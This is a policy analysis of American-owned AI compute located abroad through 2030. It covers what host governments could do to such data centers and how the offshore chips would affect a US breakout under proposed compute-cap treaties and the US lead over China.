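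In the overflow scenario, the United States runs short of power and the chips go to foreign sites. The US share of new compute falls almost to its 2022–2024 level of 60–63%. This would require American companies to own the chips in all 5 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus (including OpenAI's cluster), at xAI's Saudi site, in India's three largest announced projects (5 GW, which may include the spending above), and in about 4 GW of new European sites, all running by mid-2030.

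Power shortages alone would not put most new compute abroad. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* reports that roughly 40% of planned US data center capacity faces delays, and that large transformers can take five years to arrive. The coalition campaigns for tariffs and domestic manufacturing, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage. If 40% of the US sites due in the last year before mid-2030 open late, and the chips meant for them stay unused until they open, the offshore share of new compute rises only from 8% to 10%. If companies send all those chips abroad instead, it rises to about 30%.

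The outcome therefore depends on whether foreign sites have spare power when American sites are late. The chip shortage makes it more likely that companies will use the chips elsewhere instead of leaving them in a warehouse. But foreign builders need transformers too, and grid connections take longer in most rich countries than in the United States, so it is unlikely that all the delayed chips would move abroad.

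Ownership is the other obstacle. If 9% of new compute goes to China and 63.5% to the United States, 27.5% goes to other countries. For the share of American-controlled compute located abroad (a) to reach 25%, Americans would have to own about three quarters of that 27.5%, which is the top of the range from the project survey. Gulf governments and European companies plan to own many of their own chips, so compute abroad could grow quickly without the American-owned share rising nearly as much.

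The share abroad in 2030 seems most likely to be between 10% and 18% (about a 50% chance). A lower share (about 30%) is more likely than a higher one (about 20%) because the US share has risen this year. Published projections point toward a higher share abroad, but their foreign totals rely on early announcements.

The share is higher if it includes compute that Americans rent as well as compute they own. In the steady-share scenario, they might also rent the other 3 GW in Abu Dhabi, 1.2 GW at Sines in Portugal and about 0.5 GW at Narvik in Norway. Their offshore share in gigawatts would then be about 18% instead of 13%.

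### What the Abu Dhabi campus would do alone

In the concentration scenario, which doesn't include the campus, American companies would own about 410 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 8.3% of them abroad. The whole campus would add about 11 million if it were finished at the density that Epoch AI expects for OpenAI's later buildings. If American companies owned that compute, the share abroad would rise to 10.7%. With Voronoi's figure of 23 million for the campus, which would require much newer chips, the share would rise to about 13%.

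The effect in gigawatts is about five points, from 9% to about 15%. A megawatt at the campus counts the same as any other, even if its chips are two years older than the newest ones in Texas.

OpenAI's 1 GW cluster alone would add about half a percentage point to the share of compute abroad by 2030. If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI thinks likely for that cluster, the campus adds nothing to the American-owned share, however large it gets. If the campus were full of American-owned GB300s today, the offshore share would rise from 13% to about 30%. The campus would be a modest part of the total by 2030 because the rest of the stock will have grown about sixteenfold.

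### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The US share of new compute in Epoch AI's import database, updated in November 2026, is the clearest signal of which scenario is happening. Half a year of data is not enough to tell the concentration scenario from a steady share, because the two differ by only 4.5 points and miscounting servers that pass through Mexico could account for half of that. Full-year figures for 2027 and 2028 would be more convincing, especially if both were above 75% or both below it.

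Company accounts provide a rougher check. If AI hardware makes up half of the growth in assets at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and 29% of their other growth is abroad, each scenario implies a different foreign share of their total asset growth. The most recent figure for that share is 23.6%, which falls between the steady-share and overflow scenarios, though exchange rates may have raised it.

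| Observable figure | Concentration | Steady share | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of new AI compute, 2027 and 2028 | 78% or more | 73–74% | 63–64% |
| Foreign share of asset growth at the four companies | 18–19% | 21% | 27% |
| American-owned capacity abroad that opens after mid-2028 or is under construction by the end of that year | About 3 GW | About 5 GW | About 10 GW |
| Owner of the chips in the Abu Dhabi campus | G42, for nearly all | Google or Microsoft, for about 2 GW | American companies, for nearly all |

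Construction should be the most reliable sign by late 2028. Large sites take up to two years to build, so most of those opening by mid-2030 should be visible in satellite images by then, though the images can't show who owns the chips. In the scenarios, about two thirds of the new foreign capacity opens in the last two years, which gives the figures in the third row.

Build times in the United States would give an earlier warning of overflow. If projects approved in 2026 take three years or more, instead of the two that Carnegie Endowment researchers expect, and construction abroad slows less, companies will have a strong reason to send chips abroad in 2029 and 2030, the years that matter most.

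## What could a host government do to American data centers on its soil?

A host government can shut down an American data center within hours or days, because the site depends on local electricity and network links. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, and running them without the owner's help is harder still. Engineers could probably get part of a seized site with Nvidia chips working within weeks or months, but there seems to be no public case of a state trying. The nearest precedents are a Dutch dispute over a chipmaker, Russian takeovers of Western companies, and two small data centers in Finland and Wyoming.

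### Stopping, watching and using

A host government needs only physical control of the site to stop Americans from using the chips. It can cut the power at the substation or lock the gate without any passwords, and operators in the United States can't prevent it.

To monitor how the Americans use the chips, the host government needs information that usually only the operator has. The electricity meter shows roughly how many chips are working. The pattern of the load may also indicate the kind of work, since training tends to draw steady power while demand from users rises and falls over the day. But to learn which model is being trained, the government needs the operator's records or inspectors who can log in to the machines. Richardson and colleagues cite proposals for operators to keep such records and check AI companies' promises about compute use. They also warn that a legal claim over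 a data center gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates.

Checks would also have to be almost continuous. A site with 100 MW of IT power holds about 125,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. A training run using the whole site at 30% of that speed would pass 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about seven and a half hours. European Union law already requires data centers above 500 kW to report their energy use, but only once a year.

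To use the chips itself, the government needs the building, power, undamaged hardware, administrator access, software and engineers who know how to run it, all at the same time.

A step that serves one of these aims can defeat another. A sudden power cut stops the chips but also wipes their working memory, including any keys that unlock the disks, so inspectors may find little to read. A government that wanted to use the chips would keep the power on, cut the outside network so that the operator couldn't erase the machines remotely, and keep the staff away from them.

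The table lists the main actions a host government could take, in rough order of speed. The times are estimates and assume that the government already has the legal authority to act.

| Means | Who has to act | Time to take effect | Effect | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Utility, grid company or landlord | Hours, or days if generators run | Stops the chips | Run on generators, move work abroad |
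| Cutting network links | Telecom companies | Hours | Stops remote use | Finish jobs whose data are on site |
| Barring staff | Police or landlord | A day | Stops repairs | Run the site remotely |
| Court or emergency orders | Directors of the local subsidiary | Days to weeks | Forces reports or blocks decisions | Appeal, withdraw accounts and keys |
| Suspending permits | Regulators, local authorities | Weeks to months | Stops growth, perhaps operation | Sue, claim damages |
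| Blocking hardware exports | Customs | Days | Keeps the chips in the country | Erase data, lock the machines |
| State management | New managers, local staff | Days on paper, months in practice | Gives control of the subsidiary | End software support and licences |
| Seizure | Police, courts, engineers | Days to years | Gives ownership of the hardware | All of the above |

### Power, networks and staff

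The Finnish case shows how a power cut works in practice. On 25 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian internet company Yandex lost grid power at its data center in Mäntsälä. Its electricity supplier had ended a contract that was due to run until 2026 and would not say why, according to The Register's *Off the grid, Day 10* (2022). The local utility, Nivos, said the 40 MW site had lost its connection because it no longer had an energy contract, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Yandex seeks new electricity contract as Finland data center runs on diesel*. In the second week of the outage, the site was still running on diesel, apparently at reduced capacity.

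Finland's government did not publicly order the cut, and Yandex itself was not under sanctions. So the case is good evidence that a couple of local companies can cut off a data center, but weak evidence of what a government can legally order. The cut also had a downside for the host. The town had to burn fuel oil and natural gas to replace Yandex's waste heat, which the company said had warmed 75% of the area's homes.

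Diesel is a much weaker defence for a large AI site. Generators burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 200 MW site would need about 1.2 million litres a day, or more than 30 tanker loads, and police could stop the tankers at the gate. BeBeez, a business news site, reports that the second, third and fourth buildings at Nebius's Mäntsälä data center will not use generators, partly because the Finnish grid is so reliable. Cutting the power to those buildings would take effect almost at once.

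A legislature can also pass a law in advance that denies power to foreign-controlled data centers. Florida bars public utilities from knowingly supplying large sites that "foreign entities of concern" own or control, according to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*. That law targets America's rivals, but a host government could pass a similar one against American companies.

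Cutting a data center's network links stops it from serving users and stops the operator from logging in remotely. A training run can still continue if the data and software are already on site, but the finished model would be stuck in the building until someone reconnected the site or carried the disks out. A host could therefore use a network cut to hold on to a model, but couldn't rely on it to stop training.

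Barring staff does little on the first day, because operators run much of a data center remotely, but the effect grows as equipment fails. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s. Engineers can fix many faults with a remote restart, but someone on site has to replace broken parts. Barring staff also sends away the people a host would most need if it wanted to run the data center itself.

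### Orders to the local company

American companies usually own foreign data centers through a local subsidiary, which has to obey local law. The Dutch government's treatment of Nexperia shows how quickly a government can issue orders under that law. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and electronics, and is a Dutch-headquartered subsidiary of the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act over fears that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and money abroad. This was the first use of the act since 1952, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

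The Dutch order against Nexperia let the minister block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains that the order could last at most a year. Nexperia could ask a court to review it, but doing so would not have suspended it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). A host with a similar law could therefore block an American subsidiary's decision to ship its chips home or close the site, and the block would stay in force during a court challenge.

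In October 2025, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam went further than the minister. At the request of individual board members, it suspended Nexperia's chief executive, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and moved all but one of the company's shares to an administrator. The owner kept its property but lost its majority of the votes, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains. The government says it had no part in the court's measures.

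The Dutch government's control over Nexperia did not extend beyond the Netherlands. The company's chips went to Dongguan in southern China for packaging, and in October China blocked their export. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and China lifted the block only after Presidents Trump and Xi met late that month, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after he issued it.

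Nexperia remains split. The court-appointed officials say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a Chinese lawsuit. Wingtech says that most violations carry fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. It also says that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

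The legal side of the case applies well to data centers. In a friendly, law-bound country, a minister gained a veto over a foreign-owned company in one day, and a court soon removed its chief executive. The fines would be a weaker deterrent. The maximum, €300 million (about $330 million), is what a 100 MW AI site earns in about seven weeks under the Carnegie model's assumptions, so an American owner with a strong reason to disobey might pay it and still disobey.

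In practice, the host of an American data center would be in a position closer to China's than to the Netherlands', because it would control the facility but not the company's headquarters. The Dutch held Nexperia's headquarters but lost its factory in China. The Chinese unit had a working plant, but said that the Dutch side had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Nexperia now accuses Wingtech and others of building an independent Chinese supply chain, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. If so, China, a technically capable country, replaced the missing inputs in about a year. But Nexperia's chips are simple and its local managers sided with the Chinese owner, while the staff of an American data center might refuse to help the host.

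### An order against a data center

The United States has itself used such powers against a foreign-owned data center. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company that Chinese nationals mostly owned, to leave a cryptocurrency-mining site within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024) sets out the terms:

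- MineOne had to stop all physical and "logical" access at once, which included remote logins, except as needed to comply.
- It had 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land.
- It had to certify every week that it was complying.
- Officials could inspect its networks, hardware, software and data.

The US order forcing MineOne to divest its Wyoming site is the closest legal model for action against American sites abroad, because it covers both stopping a site's operations and monitoring it. But the order came almost two years after the land was purchased, and Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* counts it as only the eighth presidential order of its kind. The site later went up for sale, according to CoStar News' *Wyoming data center site up for grabs after US bans China-controlled firm*. MineOne was a small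 company with little means to retaliate. A ban on remote logins works only if the owner obeys it, so a host that expects resistance would also have to cut the site's network connection.

An order to hand over records may also fail if the local subsidiary doesn't hold them and the parent company faces an American order not to share them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Government Intervention in Extremis* (2022) warns that if a government gains access to a cloud provider's systems in an emergency, officials could reach data they would normally need a warrant to see, and intruders could get in if officials don't secure their own access.

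### Permits and customs

Suspending permits is slow but gives a host strong bargaining power. The host has more leverage than it had while competing for the investment, because a company that has spent billions on a site can't move the building or the grid connection. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide to such disputes by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists zoning, water, power and data-processing approvals among the points where officials can delay or stop a site. A host could renew an operating permit on condition that the operator report its training runs. This might get information that an outright demand wouldn't, because the company would want to keep earning.

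Companies can sometimes claim damages under investment treaties. Peru withdrew the decree behind a Canadian company's silver project after local protests, and a tribunal ruled that this amounted to expropriation. But tribunals usually award money rather than order a government to restore a permit. American companies would have trouble bringing such a claim directly against the UAE, Ireland or Japan, because the United States has no bilateral investment treaty with any of them. They would need to own the site through a company in a country that has such a treaty with the host country.

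Customs officers can stop the owner from taking the chips home. The first phase of Stargate UAE would fill about 1,400 racks, each holding 72 chips and weighing more than a tonne, so the owner could not move them out unnoticed over a weekend. An export block gives the host time to decide what to do with the chips, but the owner can respond by erasing the disks and locking the machines.

China's export block on Nexperia is only a partial precedent. It stopped finished products from leaving the country and affected car factories within weeks. A data center delivers its output by cable, so a customs block would stop only the machines from leaving.

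### State management and seizure

Russia has gone further than the Netherlands. In April 2023 President Putin signed a decree that allowed the state to take over management of assets belonging to companies from "unfriendly" countries. He applied it immediately to the Russian power businesses of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July he added the local businesses of the French food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg. The owners kept their shares on paper but could no longer appoint managers.

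Carlsberg replied by ending the licences that let its Russian company, Baltika, brew its international brands. Baltika went on making beer, and in November 2023 Russian authorities arrested two of its managers. Danone and Carlsberg later sold their Russian businesses to local buyers.

These takeovers show that a determined government can replace the managers of a foreign subsidiary in a day and put pressure on the staff. They are weaker evidence about whether it could run a data center. The power stations and breweries had local workers and could buy most of their supplies locally, so when a licence was withdrawn, Baltika lost some brands but still had working breweries. A cloud data center runs on its owner's private software, and without that software the host may have only powered-up machines that nobody can log in to.

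Google's experience in Russia is a closer parallel, though it involved no large data center. In 2022 Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's local subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. Google Search and YouTube still worked because Google ran them from other countries.

A host government that seizes a data center outright legally owns it as well as managing it. It can then sell the chips or move them to another site, but seizure doesn't give it any passwords.

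### Running seized chips without the owner

The first obstacle for a host government that seized a data center would be getting into the machines. Large cloud companies fit many of their servers with security chips that check the basic software at start-up and can block anything the owner hasn't approved. They also encrypt the disks and can keep the keys in another country. An operator that expects a seizure can delete the keys, which makes the data unreadable in minutes without anyone touching the disks. The host would then have no access to the trained models or customer data.

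The value of seized hardware depends mostly on who designed it. Nvidia sells its chips to thousands of customers, publishes the software that runs them, and says they contain no kill switch. Engineers can wipe an ordinary Nvidia server and install a fresh system, unless the owner has locked its start-up software. Google's TPUs are much harder to reuse because they depend on Google's own software and network equipment, and few engineers outside Google and its customers have worked with them. A host that seized TPUs might never get useful work out of them.

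The next problem is the network between the chips. The operator's software directs traffic on it during a large training run, and a host would have to rebuild that software for a cluster it didn't design. It could skip most of that work by using the chips in small groups. One server or rack is enough to answer users' requests with many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

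Even a badly run site could therefore be valuable. If a host got a tenth of 100,000 GB300s working, it would have about 25,000 H100-equivalents, four times the compute of Japan's national cluster, ABCI 3.0. If 10% of the working chips failed each year and none were replaced, 81% would still work after two years, and engineers could use other parts from the broken machines as spares.

A host with experienced engineers, undamaged Nvidia hardware and some cooperative local staff could perhaps get the first servers running within weeks and a large training cluster within several months. These are guesses, and the condition of the hardware matters most. Staff can lock the servers with an hour's warning, and if they have a day and are willing to break things, they can do damage that takes far longer to repair.

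### Abu Dhabi compared with Dublin and Tokyo

At the Abu Dhabi campus, the landlord is nearly an arm of the state and state-owned utilities can supply the power. The government could therefore cut the power or close the gates without asking a court or an independent company. The UAE's plan to spread the campus over several sites wouldn't change this if Emirati companies still owned the buildings.

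The UAE is also closer than most hosts to being able to use the chips. G42 probably owns those at Stargate UAE, so the government wouldn't need to seize them, but it would need to replace OpenAI and Oracle as operators. Emirati institutions have trained their own language models, such as Falcon and Jais, so the country has some of the necessary engineers. G42's subsidiary Khazna is the landlord and can presumably see how much power and cooling each hall uses. If G42 owns the chips, it could also demand usage records in its contracts, but the partners have not published those terms.

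The UAE would have something to lose by using these powers. The Straits Times reported that the country accepted limits on its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips. Washington could respond by stopping further deliveries. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, so a shutdown could also interrupt government services.

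Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own large data centers in Ireland. The state owns the company that runs the national grid there too, but a minister can't simply tell it to disconnect a customer. An independent regulator sets the rules for connections, and the data center's owner can go to court, so the legal decision would probably take much longer than disconnecting the data center.

The regulator's past actions were aimed at limiting growth. It stopped new data center connections around Dublin in 2021 and allowed them again in December 2025, on condition that each new site have generators or batteries that match the power it draws from the grid. A new Irish site that meets this condition with gas generators could keep running after a grid cut, so the government would have to stop its gas as well to shut it down.

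Japan's utilities are mostly private regional companies regulated by the national government. In a shortage, the government can order large customers to use less electricity. It did so in the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when it told all large users around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15%. Singling out American data centers without a shortage would require another legal basis, and the owners could challenge it.

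A host government would find it much harder to use the chips in Dublin or Tokyo than in Abu Dhabi. In Dublin and Tokyo, the American company owns the building and the hardware, employs the staff, and may have designed the chips itself. The host would have to seize the site and probably pay compensation, and the owner would have time to lock the machines while the case was in court.

The contrast is partly between types of site, since the UAE has both. Its government could turn off Microsoft's chips in the country as easily as the ones at Stargate UAE, but it would have to take Microsoft's chips from the company before it could use them.

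## How would compute abroad change what the United States could do in a breakout?

If the United States broke a compute cap and every host government shut off the American-owned chips on its soil, American companies would still own about seven times as much compute at home as China has. A training run that takes 30 days on all American-owned chips would take 34.5 days without the 13% that are abroad today, or 40 days if 25% were abroad. The chips abroad would matter more to inspectors, because they have about as much computing power as all the chips in China and a treaty that covered only American soil would miss them.

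### The breakout calculation

A training run needs a certain number of operations, and how long it takes depends on how fast the available chips can do them:

operations = chips × speed of each chip × share of time in use × seconds.

Scher and colleagues use this formula to justify the 16-chip limit in their draft treaty. They assume that H100s do 8-bit arithmetic and are in use half the time. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second, so each chip averages about 10^15. Sixteen unmonitored chips would therefore take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

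The same formula works for a whole country. American companies own roughly 25.6 million H100-equivalents, 80% of the world's 32 million, and China has about 3.2 million.

| Operations in the run | Whole American stock | Without the 13% abroad | Without 25% abroad | China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (ceiling in the draft treaty) | 39 seconds | 45 seconds | 52 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 10^26 (permission threshold in the repealed diffusion rule) | 65 minutes | 75 minutes | 87 minutes | 9 hours |
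| 10^28 | 4.5 days | 5.2 days | 6.0 days | 36 days |
| 10^29 | 45 days | 52 days | 60 days | 362 days |

No government could put every chip on one run, so real times would be much longer. The calculated times would also be about three times as long with 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed, the more cautious assumption used earlier for a single site. Neither change affects the ratios between the columns. The offshore share doesn't matter at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24, because either country could pass it within minutes.

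The share matters only if a dangerous model needs far more computation than that. Nobody knows how much it needs, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year. At that rate, six weeks of algorithmic progress would make up for losing 13% of the chips, and about three months for losing 25%.

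Some proposals choose a minimum breakout time and derive chip limits from it. *AI breakout time* argues for limits that would keep any state at least two to three years away from a dangerous model, because estimates of breakout time could easily be wrong by a factor of three and slow institutions need about a year to react. The fewer chips a state may hold, the stronger the models it can safely keep. If breakout time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, a country with a breakout time of two years would have 2.3 years after losing 13% of its chips and 2.7 years after losing 25%.

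The effect may be smaller than that. In Gan's model, progress depends on the square root of research compute, so a lab with a quarter fewer chips works only 13% more slowly. At full speed, the leading country in his scenario takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By his equations, losing 13% of its compute would stretch this to 18.8 months, and losing 25% would stretch it to 19.7. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but the square root is a reasonable guess at diminishing returns, and it makes the offshore chips less important.

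Both calculations assume that new chips keep arriving. Nearly all of them come through Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. If chip deliveries stopped for a year in which the stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold, the United States would end the year with 40% of the compute it expected. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore slow a long breakout more than all the countries that host American data centers combined, but they could do little to slow one that lasted a month.

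### What treaty drafts say about chips abroad

The draft by Scher and colleagues assigns duties by jurisdiction, regardless of who owns the chips. Each party has 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction and bring it into a declared facility. It must then update its register at least every 90 days. It must also stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training above the ceiling. For CoreWeave's building in Norway, these duties would fall on the Norwegian government, even though the chips are American.

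The United States might share the responsibility. The draft's first article refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction can extend beyond territory, but the draft doesn't define the term. Under the nationality principle, the United States could claim jurisdiction over an American company's chips in Norway, and China would probably insist that it do so.

Other provisions would make foreign chips harder to use in a breakout:

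- An owner who wants to move chips, at home or across a border, must give 14 days' notice and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve.
- American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve in writing any run above 10^22 operations.
- The council that governs the treaty may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no party can stockpile them for a breakout.

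The draft also allows for mechanisms to let the council disable chips remotely. The council at first consists of only the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so Washington could block an order against its own companies. A host government could cut power to the chips without the council's approval.

A host outside the treaty is harder to deal with because it could keep inspectors away from American chips even if Washington and Beijing both wanted them inside. The draft presumes that parties will refuse to send chips to such countries, but American companies may already have some there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that need no cooperation from a suspected state, such as satellite images, from inspections, which work only if the state has joined the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*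 (2025) makes a similar distinction for locating chips. Inspectors could start counting chips right away, but they need access to the building. Chips that report their own location would avoid this problem, but they need new hardware.

Few proposals go into this much detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that seven include a register of chip locations. The draft by Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities and restrict cloud access for countries outside the treaty, and no other proposal would do either. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that wherever there is enough compute to break the agreement, someone has to control it, which applies to foreign sites as much as to domestic ones. They assess only whether enforcement is technically feasible and do not address sovereignty, which is the main difficulty with American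 chips on foreign soil.

### The lead over China

American companies own about 80% of the world's compute and China has about 10%, so if the American total is 100 units, China's is 12.5. The table shows how the American lead changes if the United States can no longer use the chips abroad, or if China starts using them.

| Case | American compute | Chinese compute | Lead | Time for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
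| Nothing changes | 100 | 12.5 | 8 to 1 | 30 days |
| Hosts shut off the 13% abroad | 87 | 12.5 | 7.0 to 1 | 34.5 days |
| Hosts shut off 25% abroad | 75 | 12.5 | 6 to 1 | 40 days |
| The 13% goes to China | 87 | 25.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 34.5 days |
| The 25% goes to China | 75 | 37.5 | 2 to 1 | 40 days |

A transfer to China reduces the US lead far more than a shutdown does, because China starts from a small base. Thirteen units are a modest loss for the United States but would double China's compute. The transfer would delay the American run no more than a shutdown would, but it would matter more if China were the one to break out. In Gan's example, a follower with as much compute as the paused leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

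The true ratio could be higher or lower than 8 to 1. Koopmanschap and Barten report an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, including 1.12 million that belong to China. On that count, Americans would lead by about 14 to 1, or 9 to 1 after adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to China's total. If China can also use the chips it rents abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates are about a fifth of its compute, the lead is nearer 6 to 1. The lead could widen by 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips.

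The table is based on four assumptions: every American chip works on a single run from the first day; twice as many chips do the work in half the time; every host acts at once and shuts off everything; and the chips that go to China work as well there as they did for their owners.

The last of these is very doubtful, because dozens of governments, many of them American allies, would have to seize the chips, get them running, and then let China use them. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warns that Gulf governments could turn back to Chinese competitors or try to take control of the chips, and an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) expects them to keep hedging between the United States and China. But the American-owned chips documented in the Gulf are only 0.1% of the American stock. If every host sided with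 China but got only a tenth of its chips working for China, the American lead would still be 6.3 to 1 with 13% of American compute abroad, and 5 to 1 with 25% abroad.

The weakest assumption, made in the first row, is that all 100 units work as one machine. If they don't, the 30-day figure is of little use as a forecast. The ratios would still hold if chips at home and abroad were equally easy to use, but they probably aren't.

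The table also assumes that the US government commands only American-owned chips. In an emergency, it might also take over foreign-owned chips in the United States. The country hosts 72% of the world's compute, or 90 units. With all 90, the 30-day run would take about 33 days, so taking over the foreign-owned chips could replace about a quarter of the compute lost abroad.

### Would the foreign chips join the run?

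The documented foreign sites are smaller than the largest American ones. The table shows how long each site would take to complete a run of 10^27 operations on its own, under the same assumptions about speed and use as before. The size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 is estimated from its power, and the size of the Huawei site is calculated from Epoch AI's finding that it has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

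| Site | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | about 1.6 million | 7 |
| Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 15 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia (owner of the chips unknown) | 584,000 | 20 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase (chips probably G42's) | 253,000 | 46 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, China | about 110,000 | 105 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | 51,000 | 227 |

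CoreWeave's building, the only one of these foreign sites known to hold American-owned chips, would need more than seven months. An ordinary cloud region with 27,000 H100-equivalents, the rough average estimated earlier, would need 14 months.

Larger foreign sites are coming, but American sites are growing too. OpenAI's full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, would be bigger than Colossus 2 is now. But by its projected date of January 2028, the largest American site should have about 6 million, if the record for compute at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, the rate Epoch AI has found.

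Small foreign sites could contribute more if they worked together or with sites in the United States. In ordinary training the chips exchange results after every step, so a slow link leaves them all idle. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their copies. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a link of 25 gigabits a second can send in about 11 minutes. That is little time if the sites exchange copies every few hours. The harder problem is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so each step improves the model a little less.

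Companies have trained models across multiple sites, but not at this scale between continents. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. It reported that the chips were busy 83% of the time, compared with 96% when only American sites took part. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training jobs. Those sites are in one country and have a dedicated network between them.

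If the same penalty applied to a very large run, the foreign chips would make almost no difference. All 100 units, busy 83% of the time, would do the work of 83 fully busy units, while the 87 at home, busy 96% of the time, would do the work of 83.5. A run of 112 chips is weak evidence about a run of millions, and engineers could avoid the slowdown by having the sites work more independently. Still, the calculation shows that adding foreign chips to a domestic run won't necessarily speed it up.

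Chips abroad can help train a model without joining the main training run in the United States. In a lot of modern training, a model attempts problems many times and learns from the successful attempts. Chips anywhere can generate these attempts, because they send back only text and scores. Chips abroad can also serve users, which frees chips in the United States for training.

The share of compute that serves users is uncertain. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that training recently took up nearly 70% of AI data center capacity and forecasts that this share will fall. Gan assumes that a lab at full speed spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has proposed a legal limit under which 80% would go to customers and 20% to research and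 development.

These figures matter because a government that loses its foreign chips has to decide whether to keep serving users. Serving everyone takes the whole loss out of its research compute, while cutting users off frees far more compute than it lost abroad. Each row below shows a job that would take 30 days on the research compute available before the breakout.

| Compute in research before the breakout | 13 units lost abroad, users still served | 13 units lost abroad, all chips at home on the run |
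|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 units (*AI Sovereignty*) | 37 days | 24 days |
| 50 of 100 units (Gan) | 41 days | 17 days |
| 20 of 100 units (Kokotajlo's limit) | 86 days | 7 days |

The chips that serve users at home are therefore a bigger reserve for a breakout than the chips abroad. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a similar concern from Tom Davidson, who calls compute that a treaty keeps away from frontier research "dry tinder" because a government could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed. A treaty that counted only research compute would miss this reserve. A government would probably cut only some services, since hospitals, banks and the armed forces also use these models.

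### Can host governments hold the United States back?

Some analysts worry that Washington is giving foreign governments leverage over its AI capacity. Winter-Levy, one of the Carnegie researchers who modelled data center sites, warned in TIME's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports* that a large part of US computing power could end up in states whose interests differ from America's. Those states could then put pressure on US foreign policy, since a host can cut a data center's power within hours.

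The figures so far don't suggest that a single host country could slow a US breakout much by shutting down data centers. If Malaysia shut down the whole Nusajaya site and all its chips were American-owned, the United States would lose 2.3% of its compute, and the 30-day run would take less than a day longer. Losing the full Abu Dhabi campus in 2030 would remove 2.7% of American compute, even if American companies owned all its chips. Only a coalition of many hosts could take away the whole 13%, and its members would have to agree within days to act against their main supplier of chips.

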